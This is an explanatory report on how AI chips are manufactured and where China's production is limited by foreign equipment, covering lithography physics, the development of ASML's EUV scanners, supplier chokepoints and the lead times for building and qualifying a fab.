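# Chip-making equipment as a limit on China's AI chip production

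## How an AI chip is made and where production can be blocked

AI chips are processors that do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia leads the market. Chinese companies, above all the electronics group Huawei, design chips that compete with Nvidia's inside China. Nvidia and Huawei both hand their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips under contract. Production depends on machines, memory and chemicals from a few suppliers, most of them in the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and South Korea. The United States and its allies have restricted sales of many of these goods to China to limit how much AI computing power it can build. How well the restrictions work depends on which production steps Chinese firms can perform with Chinese-made equipment, and on how soon they can take over the rest.

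### The parts of one chip

Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, is a useful example because analysts have taken it apart. The research institute Epoch AI points out that "chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of patterned silicon, or the complete package that goes into a server. The 910C package holds two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, which do the computing, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and feed it to the logic dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists 128 GB of memory, or 16 GB a stack, and a peak speed of 780 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in AI training. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 2,500 trillion.

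A logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 mm², roughly the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so designers who want more computing power place several dies side by side. The market research firm TrendForce puts one HBM stack at about 85 mm². Eight stacks take up about 680 mm² of the package, about half the area of the logic dies.

### From blank wafer to working dies

Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how a fab, or chip factory, processes the wafer. A deposition machine coats it with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. A coater/developer, or "track", then spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the film. Next, the lithography machine itself, called a scanner, projects ultraviolet light onto the photoresist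 through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. The scanner's optics shrink the image before it reaches the wafer.

In the most common type of resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble, and the developer washes them away to leave open channels. An etching machine then removes the film inside those channels, using gases for the finest patterns and liquid baths for coarser work. At some layers, an implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which helps form the transistors, the chip's switches. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, polishes the surface flat where necessary (chemical mechanical planarization, or CMP) and starts on the next layer.

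Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the one below to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Engineers call this alignment "overlay". Li puts the whole process at thousands of steps and more than three months. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished Ascend chip.

Making a chip takes so long that a fault in an early layer can stay hidden for weeks while the fab keeps spending money on the wafer. Fabs therefore inspect and measure wafers repeatedly during production. Inspection and measurement accounted for 7.4% of all spending on chip equipment in fiscal 2025, according to Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa. The management of KLA, the largest maker of inspection and measurement machines, has given a target of 9% by 2030.

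Some dies still fail, and the share that work is called the yield. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to 106 of the 910C's logic dies. The wafer's round edge cuts off about 25 of these, leaving about 80 whole dies, enough for at most 40 packages at two per package. If defects fall at random with an average density D, the share of dies of area A with no defects is e^(−D × A), so yield drops exponentially as dies get larger.

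At an illustrative density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with 45% of 400 mm² dies. One wafer would give about 21 good dies of the larger size or 64 of the smaller, and the smaller ones would add up to 1.8 times as much working silicon. Real losses are lower because designers can make some damaged dies usable by switching off the faulty part, but the effect still matters for China. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since the 950 depends much more heavily on SMIC, China's leading foundry, whose process is less mature than that of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

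### How small a scanner can print

Lithography sets the limit on how fine a chip's features can be. The governing equation is the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the scanner business, uses to explain its machines:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern of lines. The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect. It cannot exceed 1 in air, so immersion scanners raise it above 1 by filling the gap between lens and wafer with water. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the resist, the mask and the angle of the light. Better engineering lowers k1, but it physically cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

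Two kinds of scanner matter most for AI chips. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light of 193 nm and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. Standard EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nm and have an aperture of 0.33. At the limit of k1 the equation gives:

- immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm

Immersion DUV reached its resolution limit long ago. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) gives a resolution of 36.5 nm for a 2007 machine, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* specifies 38 nm for a current one. The improvements since then have been in speed and overlay. The 2007 machine processed 131 wafers an hour, compared with 295 for the model in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*.

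EUV has more room to improve. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*, the newest EUV design, with a numerical aperture of 0.55, resolves 8 nm and prints features 1.7 times smaller than standard EUV machines do. Standard machines therefore resolve 13 or 14 nm in practice. The theoretical limits are 6 nm for the new design and 10 nm for standard EUV. EUV machines are slower per exposure. Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* gives a little over 195 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E.

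A node name, such as 7 nm or 5 nm, is a label for a generation of manufacturing process and doesn't match any of these lengths. Foundries have made 7 nm chips with immersion scanners that cannot print a half-pitch below 36 nm in one exposure. They do this by multipatterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser rounds of printing and etching. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) puts the practical limit of this method at about 7 nm, below which cost and yield become increasingly hard to sustain. Leading foundries elsewhere print their most critical layers with EUV and the coarser ones with DUV. Chinese fabs have to print every layer with DUV because export controls bar EUV sales to China.

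### Memory and packaging

When the last layer is complete, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies. The 910C's memory comes from a different production line. A memory maker stacks dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, to fit far more capacity into each square millimetre of the package. Thousands of fine wires connect each stack to a logic die. A normal circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense, so the logic dies and memory stacks sit together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with copper lines running through it. A packaging firm mounts the assembly on a baseboard called the substrate and fits a metal lid that draws off heat.

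Losses compound during packaging. A 910C has ten large parts to attach, so if each attachment succeeded 99% of the time, only about 90% of packages would work. Each failure would also waste good dies and memory.

A package needs all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many packages can be made. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks. At eight stacks per package, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, however many logic dies Huawei has. Memory is also the tightest limit on Chinese production in 2026.

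Huawei designed the 910C, but the chip is poor evidence of what China can manufacture alone, because much of its hardware is foreign. A teardown found logic dies from TSMC, and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that the die was the same one analysts had examined in October 2024, and that production had stopped since then. SMIC can also make the die, but Patel and colleagues stress that it uses American, Dutch and Japanese machines to do so.

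### What makes a step a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a production step that few suppliers can perform and that a buyer cannot quickly replace with another supplier or method. A high market share alone does not make a step a chokepoint. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* examines several cases with data from about 2021. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but the technology is relatively simple, and firms in five other countries, including China, also make them. American firms sold 96% of chip-design software, but many countries design their own chips, partly because software is easier to pass on and use than a machine.

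Tracks, the machines that coat and develop wafers, are a stronger case. A fab cannot use a scanner without them, and two Japanese firms held 96% of the market for advanced tracks in Lin's data. The investment research firm Envalith says one of them, Tokyo Electron, had 91% of the market for all tracks in 2025. Advanced photomasks come from only three places in Lin's data, with Japan supplying 53%, the United States 40% and Taiwan 7%.

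Lithography meets every part of the definition. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines. For immersion DUV, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* cites 2024 shares of 98.7% for ASML and 1.3% for Japan's Nikon, which had 9% in Lin's older data. A newcomer would also have to reproduce a network of about 5,100 suppliers, some of which have close ties to ASML. The German optics maker Zeiss, for example, does its EUV work in a subsidiary that serves only ASML and is 24.9% owned by it. Customers would also be reluctant to buy a rival's machine, because scanners from different makers align layers slightly differently. TrendForce argues that a fab that mixes them loses more from lower yield than it saves on the purchase. Multipatterning can partly replace EUV, but it requires more passes through immersion scanners, nearly all of which ASML makes.

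Estimates of market share vary with how analysts define each market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the Netherlands 79% of lithography revenue in 2024 and Japan 17%. TrendForce gives ASML about 94% for the same year, but it counts only ASML, Nikon and Canon, so CSET's category is probably wider. In inspection and measurement, 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts the American firm KLA's share at 73.8% in 2025, while Henry Fund assumes about 60%.

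| Step or input | Leading firms | World market share, or nearest measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% (2024) | CSET |
| Photoresist | JSR, Fujifilm (Japan); Dow (US) | Chinese producers' share of DUV resist below 1% | AI Futures Project |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Tokyo Electron 91% (2025) | Envalith |
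| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML 98.7% (2024) | AI Futures Project |
| EUV scanners | ASML, with optics from Zeiss (Germany) | ASML 100% | AI Futures Project |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% (2024) | CSET |
| Polishing (CMP) | Applied Materials (US) | US 60% (2024) | CSET |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | KLA 60–74% (2025) | Henry Fund; 24/7 Wall St. |
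| Making logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | Revenue: TSMC $122 billion (2025), SMIC $8 billion (2024) | AI Futures Project |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Chinese makers only beginning to expand output (2026) | Epoch AI |
| Advanced packaging tools | Applied Materials (US) and others | US 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% (2024) | CSET |

American firms lead in most of the machine categories, but not in scanners or tracks, and most HBM comes from South Korea. The United States therefore cannot close every chokepoint without help from allied governments. China's position also varies greatly by category. Between 2019 and 2024, its share of dry etching rose by nine percentage points, while its share of lithography barely changed. Its share of atomic layer deposition, the most precise way of laying down films, was still under 1%. CSET warns against inferring technical ability from such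 figures. They lag behind events, and a sale counts the same whether the machine makes simple chips or advanced ones.

Six Chinese companies matter most in the attempt to replace these suppliers:

- Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and firms affiliated with it develop chip-making machines.
- SMIC, founded in 2000, is the country's leading foundry and produces logic dies for Huawei at the 7 nm node.
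- CXMT, founded in 2016, is China's largest memory maker and is now expanding into HBM.
- Naura sells etching, deposition and cleaning machines, and TrendForce ranked it seventh in the world among equipment makers in the third quarter of 2025.
- AMEC specialises in etching and counts TSMC and SK Hynix among its customers, although Lin notes that its machines do not etch the finest features of TSMC's chips.
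- SMEE, founded in 2002 to build Chinese lithography machines, has achieved steady sales only with i-line scanners, which use 365 nm light and serve older types of chip.

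## How an EUV machine works and why only one company makes it

An EUV scanner does the same job as a DUV scanner, but ASML could reuse little of the older design. Glass and air both absorb 13.5 nm light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and works in a vacuum. Its lasers cannot emit this wavelength, so they heat tin until the tin emits it. TrendForce estimates that the light source, the optics, the photomask and the exposure environment each took about ten years of research to approach production quality. It also estimates that an EUV machine costs $100–300 million, compared with $20–50 million for a DUV machine.

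### Making light from tin

The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Its droplet generator pushes molten tin through a nozzle in a thin jet, which breaks into tiny drops. These merge in flight into droplets 20 to 30 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). About 50,000 droplets cross the vacuum chamber every second, at 70 metres a second according to ASML. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into plasma at about 500,000 °C. Tin atoms in the plasma lose up to 13 electrons each, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and give off a broad spectrum of radiation that includes EUV.

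At that speed the droplets fly 1.4 mm apart, and one arrives every 20 millionths of a second. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (2017), by Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues at ASML and Cymer, reports that droplets typically stay within 2 micrometres of their intended position and that the interval between them must not vary by more than a fraction of a percent. A badly aimed pulse wastes laser energy. Each burst of plasma also disturbs the next droplet, which limits how close together the droplets can be. Doubling the number of droplets per second would halve the gap to 0.7 mm unless they flew twice as fast, and faster droplets need higher gas pressure in the generator.

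The German company Trumpf supplies the carbon dioxide laser, which emits infrared light and amplifies its pulses in five stages. The laser usually stands on the floor below the scanner, and mirrors carry its beam up through the ceiling. The laser has to deliver more than 20 kW to produce 200 W of usable EUV light.

A large curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner. Tin constantly sprays towards the collector. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows the fast particles before they hit, and it also reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas, stannane, that pumps can remove. Some of the stannane breaks down on the chamber walls or the mirror and leaves its tin behind. Hydrogen also absorbs EUV light, so adding more of it means losing more light. Engineers accept a loss of up to 20–30%.

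If the protection fails, the collector reflects less and less light, and the fab eventually has to stop the machine to replace the collector. The industry set an early lifetime target of 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years, for the most critical parts of the source. In 2017 Fomenkov and colleagues reported collectors that had lasted more than 100 billion pulses, which is 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. Current collectors usually last well over a year, according to Bits&Chips.

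### Mirrors, mask, stages and software

Zeiss makes the mirrors by coating very smooth surfaces with alternating films of molybdenum and silicon. Every boundary between films reflects a little light. If each pair of films is half a wavelength thick, about 7 nm, the weak reflections reinforce one another and the mirror reflects nearly 70% of the light. The mirror reflects this well only in a band of wavelengths about 2% wide around 13.5 nm. If each pair were 1% too thick, an error of only 0.07 nm, or about a third of the diameter of a silicon atom, the mirror's best wavelength would shift by half the width of that band.

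The shape of the surface has to be just as exact. Reflection doubles any error in height, so light reflected from a 3.4 nm bump would be half a wavelength out of step with light from the rest of the mirror, and the two would cancel out. Errors must be far smaller than that to keep the image sharp. TrendForce says Zeiss works to an accuracy finer than the diameter of a silicon atom.

The photomask is also a mirror, with a patterned light-absorbing layer on top. Scanner optics normally shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so a flaw 50 nm wide on the mask would print about 13 nm wide, the same as the finest lines a standard EUV machine can make. The flaw would appear in every copy of the pattern on every wafer.

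The machine prints one copy of the pattern, called a field, at a time. A field measures at most 26 by 33 mm, and a wafer has about 80 times that area. During each exposure, one stage moves the mask and another moves the wafer. The mask moves four times as fast because the optics shrink the pattern fourfold. At 220 wafers an hour, the machine has 16 seconds for each wafer, or a fifth of a second per field, including the move to the next one. If a stage strays by more than a few nanometres, the new layer doesn't line up with the one below. ASML's scanners have had two wafer stages since 2001, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another.

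Control software tracks the droplets, times the laser to hit them and adjusts the pulses so that the whole wafer receives nearly the same dose of light. In the finest patterns, a total dose error of more than a few percent would make the printed lines too wide or too narrow. The light sources that Fomenkov and colleagues describe contributed less than 0.5%. Other programs measure finished patterns and correct the next exposures. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, the scanners could not produce the features of advanced chips without this software. AI Futures Project says an EUV machine has millions of lines of code.

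### Why the source needs hundreds of watts

Each mirror absorbs about a third of the light that reaches it. In the scanner that Fomenkov and colleagues describe, light reflects ten times between the source and the wafer. If every mirror reflects 67%, the share that arrives is:

0.67^10 ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

Small improvements to the mirrors therefore let through much more light. If each mirror reflected 70% of the light, 2.8% would arrive, an increase of over 50%. Removing one mirror helps about as much. For the newest scanners, Zeiss cut the illuminator, which shapes the beam before it reaches the mask, from four mirrors to three.

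The share of light that actually reaches the wafer is lower than 1.8%, partly because a mirror reflects 67% only at its best wavelength. Fomenkov and colleagues calculate that to expose 100 wafers an hour, the source must supply 200 W for 0.55 W to reach the wafer. That is 0.28% of the light, the share that would arrive if each of the ten mirrors reflected 55%.

Losses before the scanner are also large. The plasma converts about 5% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, so 20 kW of laser power yields 1,000 W, spread in all directions. A collector of the size in the paper catches about 44% of it. If the collector reflects 67% of what it catches and the gas absorbs a quarter, about 220 W enters the scanner. After the scanner's own losses, roughly one part in 36,000 of the laser's power reaches the wafer.

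The power of the light source largely determines how fast the machine can work. At 100 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 36 seconds, of which about 22 are spent on exposure and 14 on moving and positioning. With a 10 W source, exposure would take 20 times as long, and output would fall to about eight wafers an hour. DUV scanners of the time exposed 200 wafers an hour with a 90 W source.

Extra light helps less once movement takes up most of the time. The same machine would expose only about 170 wafers an hour with a 600 W source, and it could never exceed 250 however bright the source was. So ASML has had to speed up the stages and the robots that load wafers, as well as make the source brighter.

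### From laboratory to production, 1997–2020

Researchers began work on EUV lithography in the late 1980s. Commercial development began in 1997, when American chipmakers led by Intel formed the EUV LLC consortium to work with US national laboratories. ASML had demonstration machines in 2006, but AI Futures Project classes the whole period up to 2019 as pre-commercial.

Much of the early work went into finding a light source that could be bright and clean enough. Engineers tried electrical discharges as well as lasers, and ASML tried xenon before tin. They also tested the fuel as a rotating solid, a tape, a spray and a liquid thread. They chose small droplets because these leave the least debris.

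ASML's first machine for chipmakers' development work was the NXE:3100. The trade publication Silicon Semiconductor reported orders for five, with deliveries from 2010. By 2011 the light sources delivered up to 10 W, a twentieth of what production required, and a planned upgrade to 20 W was late. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) described source power as a key to the throughput chipmakers needed before they would adopt EUV.

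Fomenkov and colleagues' figures show how the power rose afterwards:

| Date | Laser power | Share converted to EUV | Steady EUV power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, at customers' sites | 8 kW | 0.8% | 10 W |
| 2013, in development | 12 kW | 2.5% | 50 W |
| 2015–2016, in development | Over 20 kW | Over 5% | 210 W, for one hour |

Better conversion contributed more than stronger lasers. In the 2011 design, the droplet acted as a mirror and set off the laser as it flew past. This made the timing simple, but engineers could not control the shape of the pulse. The next design used a small laser to start each pulse and a chain of amplifiers to strengthen it. Engineers then added the flattening pulse. A droplet is much smaller than the laser's focus, so much of the beam had been missing it. Flattening spreads the tin across the beam and thins it, so more of the tin emits light. Steadier operation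 also let engineers hold back less of the output for correcting the dose, about 30% by 2013 compared with about 45% in 2011.

Running at full power for an hour was still far from running in a fab, where machines work day and night. heise online's *EUV Lithography* names tin splatter as one reason the technology was not ready for mass production for years. By 2017 the droplet generators performed well enough, and their makers were trying to make them last longer, mainly through better materials and cleaner tin. That year ASML delivered the NXE:3400B, its first machine with enough power for production. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV in 2019. In 2020 TSMC used it for its 5 nm node, 23 years after the founding of EUV LLC and about four years after the 210 W test.

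Chipmakers did part of this work themselves, using the slow NXE:3100 to start developing EUV processes five to seven years before production machines were available. According to TrendForce, ASML collects overlay and throughput data from customers' production lines and uses it to improve the next model. A TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team".

### Who paid, and why Canon and Nikon dropped out

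ASML spent well over a decade on EUV before its customers could make commercial chips with it. AI Futures Project argues that the company could do this only because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it. Chipmakers also bought early machines that were too slow for production and supplied the fab time, wafers and engineers to test them.

The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon had also worked on EUV. AI Futures Project thinks they failed at the last stage, which is building a machine that produces commercial wafers reliably and is profitable for both its maker and its buyer. ASML had overtaken both companies in 2002, the year after it introduced scanners with two wafer stages, and it extended its lead with immersion machines. Their falling market shares also left Canon and Nikon less able than ASML to fund EUV, and three of the most important customers had invested in ASML.

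A new competitor would find the finances even harder, because it would have to match ASML's spending on research and development for years without ASML's income. That spending rose from €2.0 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025. EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, or 48% of ASML's revenue from selling systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A state could cover a newcomer's costs, as China's does in part, but money alone would not provide suppliers or experienced engineers.

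### Suppliers and know-how

An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 components. ASML makes only about 15% of the parts and concentrates on research, design and final assembly. Suppliers make the rest. ASML relies on a single supplier for many EUV components because they are so specialised that a second source would rarely be economical.

ASML's most important supplier is Zeiss SMT, an optics company in which it bought a stake for €1 billion in 2016. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, and the number of scanners ASML can build depends on how many sets of optics Zeiss can deliver. ASML warns that if the supply stopped for long, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business."

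ASML's ties to its suppliers also keep competitors out. AI Futures Project reports that ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. ASML owns Cymer outright. A newcomer therefore cannot buy the hardest parts from the companies that know how to make them, and would have to develop its own optics, light source and laser at the same time. Zeiss and Trumpf led the world in their fields before EUV development began. ASML sometimes funds the research a new machine requires when suppliers cannot or will not pay for it.

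Practical skill may be harder to acquire than parts, because contracts can end and second-hand parts can reach other buyers. Much of the basic design is public. Fomenkov and colleagues give the size, speed and frequency of the droplets, explain the chemistry of the cleaning gas and describe which laser designs failed. A latecomer can use such papers to avoid dead ends like xenon, but they help less in finding out why a particular machine loses power after three weeks, or whether the scanner or the etching step that followed caused a bad wafer.

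People learn to answer such questions by working on the machines. ASML says that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually cannot be hired from other industries, and that training takes longer as the machines become more complex. In 2021 CSET asked seven semiconductor experts which input most limited China's production of chip-making equipment, and they ranked skilled people first.

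ASML needed almost ten years to develop its high-NA EUV machine, which has a numerical aperture of 0.55, even though it already had a working EUV design, established suppliers and committed customers. Its experience seems to have made the work easier, since several customers say the new machine is more mature than standard EUV was at the same stage. A company without that experience would probably need longer, so forecasters use ASML's history as a yardstick for Chinese attempts to build an EUV machine.

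### What the newest machines can do

The standard machine in 2026 is the NXE:3800E. ASML brought it up to its full specification of 220 wafers an hour in 2025, 37% more than its predecessor, and has been upgrading the machines already in customers' fabs to match. ASML's chief executive puts the speed at 230 wafers an hour. According to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, a successor, the NXE:3800F, is in development.

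The high-NA EXE:5200B exposes 175 wafers an hour, 60% more than the first high-NA model. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on high-NA machines by the end of 2025. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported in July that Intel was selling processors with some layers printed on high-NA machines. Intel had qualified those layers for both types of EUV machine and got equal yields. It can therefore add high-NA machines to its existing capacity, but the product does not yet depend on their finer resolution. ASML expects wider use of high-NA machines in high-volume production from 2027.

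A brighter light source is further off. ASML first demonstrated a 1,000 W source in April 2025, compared with about 600 W in current machines. heise online reports that the new source uses 100,000 droplets a second and hits each one three times, twice to shape it and once to heat it. ASML describes the test as a research milestone and aims to have production machines that expose 330 wafers an hour by 2030. The rest of the scanner must first be able to withstand the extra power and move the mask faster. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives a projected long-run rate of 400–500 wafers an hour.

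ASML can raise its customers' output by improving its machines or building more of them, and it is doing both. ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines for the year. It plans to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and is considering a further 30% in 2028. Demand has grown faster, and Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reported in October that the company could not meet demand from the AI industry despite record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion.

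## From order to output: how long equipment takes to arrive and work

The wait for an ASML scanner is one of several delays between the decision to build a fab and the first finished chips. The chipmaker also has to put up the building, install the machines, prove that they work on real wafers, reduce defects and process the first wafers it will sell. "Lead time" can mean any of these periods or their total. The difference matters for export controls because a ban on new scanners soon reduces output at a fab waiting for its last few machines, but takes three years or more to affect output at a fab that is still being planned.

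### Putting up the building

The machines are installed in a cleanroom, which has filtered air, a steady temperature and very little floor vibration. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in April 2021 and moved in the first machines 20 months later, in December 2022. Volume production of 4 nm chips started nearly two years after that, in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. Its joint venture in Kumamoto, Japan, which uses older and simpler processes, took about 32 months from the start of construction to volume production, compared with about 42 in Arizona.

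Unfinished buildings were still delaying ASML's deliveries in early 2026. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of ASML's January results call, says the company's growth that year would depend mainly on the progress of customers' new fabs. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* says ASML expected to ship more machines in the second half of 2026 than in the first, partly because customers' cleanrooms would not be ready earlier.

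### Waiting for a scanner

ASML took a record €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025, and according to Futurum Group it will deliver most of them in 2027. Those customers will wait between one year and a little over two. They chose part of that wait, since a customer whose cleanroom opens in 2027 has no use for a scanner before then. The wait therefore overstates how long ASML needs to build a machine.

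During 2026 the AI building boom made scanners the scarcer item. In January ASML's management said supply would not limit deliveries that year and there was "plenty of time" to prepare for 2027. By October the company expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), and some customers had asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030. Over the same nine months ASML raised its 2026 sales forecast from €34–39 billion to €44–45 billion.

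ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. ASML gave its capacity for 2026, and the percentages by which it hopes to expand, in July. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts those percentages into machines:

| Year | Standard EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 65 | About 130 |
| 2027, planned | About 85 | About 170 |
| 2028, under study in July | About 110 | About 220 |

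In October ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figures. It seems to have enough space, since Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that management wants to meet demand without new cleanrooms. The supply of optics from Zeiss is the tighter limit for both types of machine, and ASML has been lending Zeiss money to expand. The commentary site longform.social, drawing on ASML's annual report, reports that the loans totaled €1.9 billion at the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier. The loans let Zeiss start expanding sooner, but Zeiss still has to install polishing and measuring equipment and train people to use it.

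A chipmaker that cannot wait for a new scanner has few alternatives. Owners rarely part with working scanners, and ASML says about 95% of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. In the first nine months of 2026, it sold 266 new machines and only 25 used ones. Upgrading an existing scanner is quicker than buying a new one because it doesn't require a new building or another set of optics. Raising nine EUV machines from 195 to 220 wafers an hour adds slightly more capacity than one new machine. But upgrades help only chipmakers that already have scanners, and ASML has to agree to install the upgrades.

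The fab also needs tracks, etching machines and inspection equipment, so it cannot start until the last type of machine arrives.

### From delivery to finished chips

Large scanners are shipped in parts. ASML shipped the first parts of Intel's first high-NA machine in December 2023, and Intel announced in April 2024 that it had assembled the machine and begun to calibrate it. Four months is probably near the upper end for assembly, since this was the first high-NA machine at any chipmaker and an immersion scanner is much smaller. When demand is high, ASML sometimes skips part of the testing at its own factory and completes it at the customer's site, so the machine arrives earlier but needs more work before the customer can use it.

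After a scanner is assembled, engineers have to show that it prints evenly across the whole wafer, keeps its dose steady for weeks and lines up its layers with those from the fab's other scanners. They then have to adjust the resist, etching and deposition to suit it before production can begin. This stage is called qualification, and its length depends heavily on whether anyone has used that model before. A fab that adds a tenth copy of a familiar scanner can reuse most of the settings from the first nine. For a new model, the high-NA EXE:5200B, ASML shipped the first machine in April 2025 and demonstrated its full specification at a customer's site by the end of the year.

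New types of machine have taken years to reach commercial production. The NXT:1980Di, an immersion scanner capable of 7 nm production with multipatterning, appeared in 2015, and TSMC started commercial 7 nm production in 2018, according to AI Futures Project. The first production-ready EUV machine took about two years, from 2017 to 2019. TSMC was also developing a new generation of transistors in those years, so the scanners alone account for only part of these gaps. A less experienced chipmaker may need longer than TSMC did, because TSMC's engineers already knew the earlier immersion scanners in the 1980Di's line well.

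After qualification, the fab has to raise its yield. Engineers find a cause of defects, change the process and run more wafers to test the change. If they learn the result only when a wafer is finished, each attempt takes about three months. Suppose a fab starts with 0.4 defects per square centimetre and removes a quarter of the remaining defects in each round. After three rounds, or nine months, it has about 0.17, and the share of defect-free 665 mm² dies, the size used in Huawei's Ascend 910C, rises from 7% to 33%. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection machine can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests on finished wafers. If every round saved the full month and a half, the same improvement would take four and a half months. Restrictions on inspection equipment can therefore slow a fab even if it has all the scanners it needs.

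The last delay, which recurs with every batch, is the time it takes to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. ASML says this can take up to six months. Different factories make the logic and memory dies at the same time, so the delay for a package depends on whichever takes longer.

Epoch AI assumes a five-month lag between memory wafer and finished Ascend chip, which has a large effect on annual estimates while production is growing quickly. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expected to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. If the increase is steady, about 86,000 wafers started between January and July 2026 become chips before the year ends, plus at most about 25,000 started in late 2025. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 would instead give 360,000 wafers. In Epoch AI's full model, Huawei's estimated 2026 output from Chinese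 HBM fell by three-quarters when the 30,000 was treated as a year-end rate and the five-month lag was added.

### A fab approved in January 2027

Consider a Chinese fab for 7 nm logic dies, approved in January 2027. It copies a process that its owner already runs elsewhere, uses imported immersion scanners and has the export licences it needs. The durations below are assumptions based on the cases above:

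- 20 months to build the cleanroom, as in Arizona
- 20 months from ordering the scanners to receiving them, near the middle of the range for ASML's orders from late 2025
- 6 months to install and qualify the machines
- 9 months to bring the whole process to a usable yield
- 5 months to turn the first production wafers into finished AI chips

Done one after another, these steps would take 60 months. The owner can save 20 months by ordering the scanners on the day construction starts, so that they arrive as the cleanroom opens. In the meantime, it can also hire and train engineers at its existing fab, order photomasks and book packaging capacity. The remaining steps have to happen in sequence, because a scanner must arrive before engineers can qualify it, and the process must be running before they can measure its yield. Finished chips would then appear after 40 months, in May 2030.

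This schedule allows 15 months from the first machine to volume production, compared with about two years in Arizona. At Arizona's pace, the first chips would come in early 2031. The scanner date is optimistic too, since ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. If the scanners came six months late, every later step would be delayed by six months. Finishing the building early would save no time unless the scanners also came early.

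A fab that cannot import scanners has to rely on a Chinese model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, SMIC has been testing a domestic immersion scanner since September 2025 and aims to bring it into a production line from 2027, if it passes qualification. The first machines are going to fabs for testing, not volume production, and planned output is only about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

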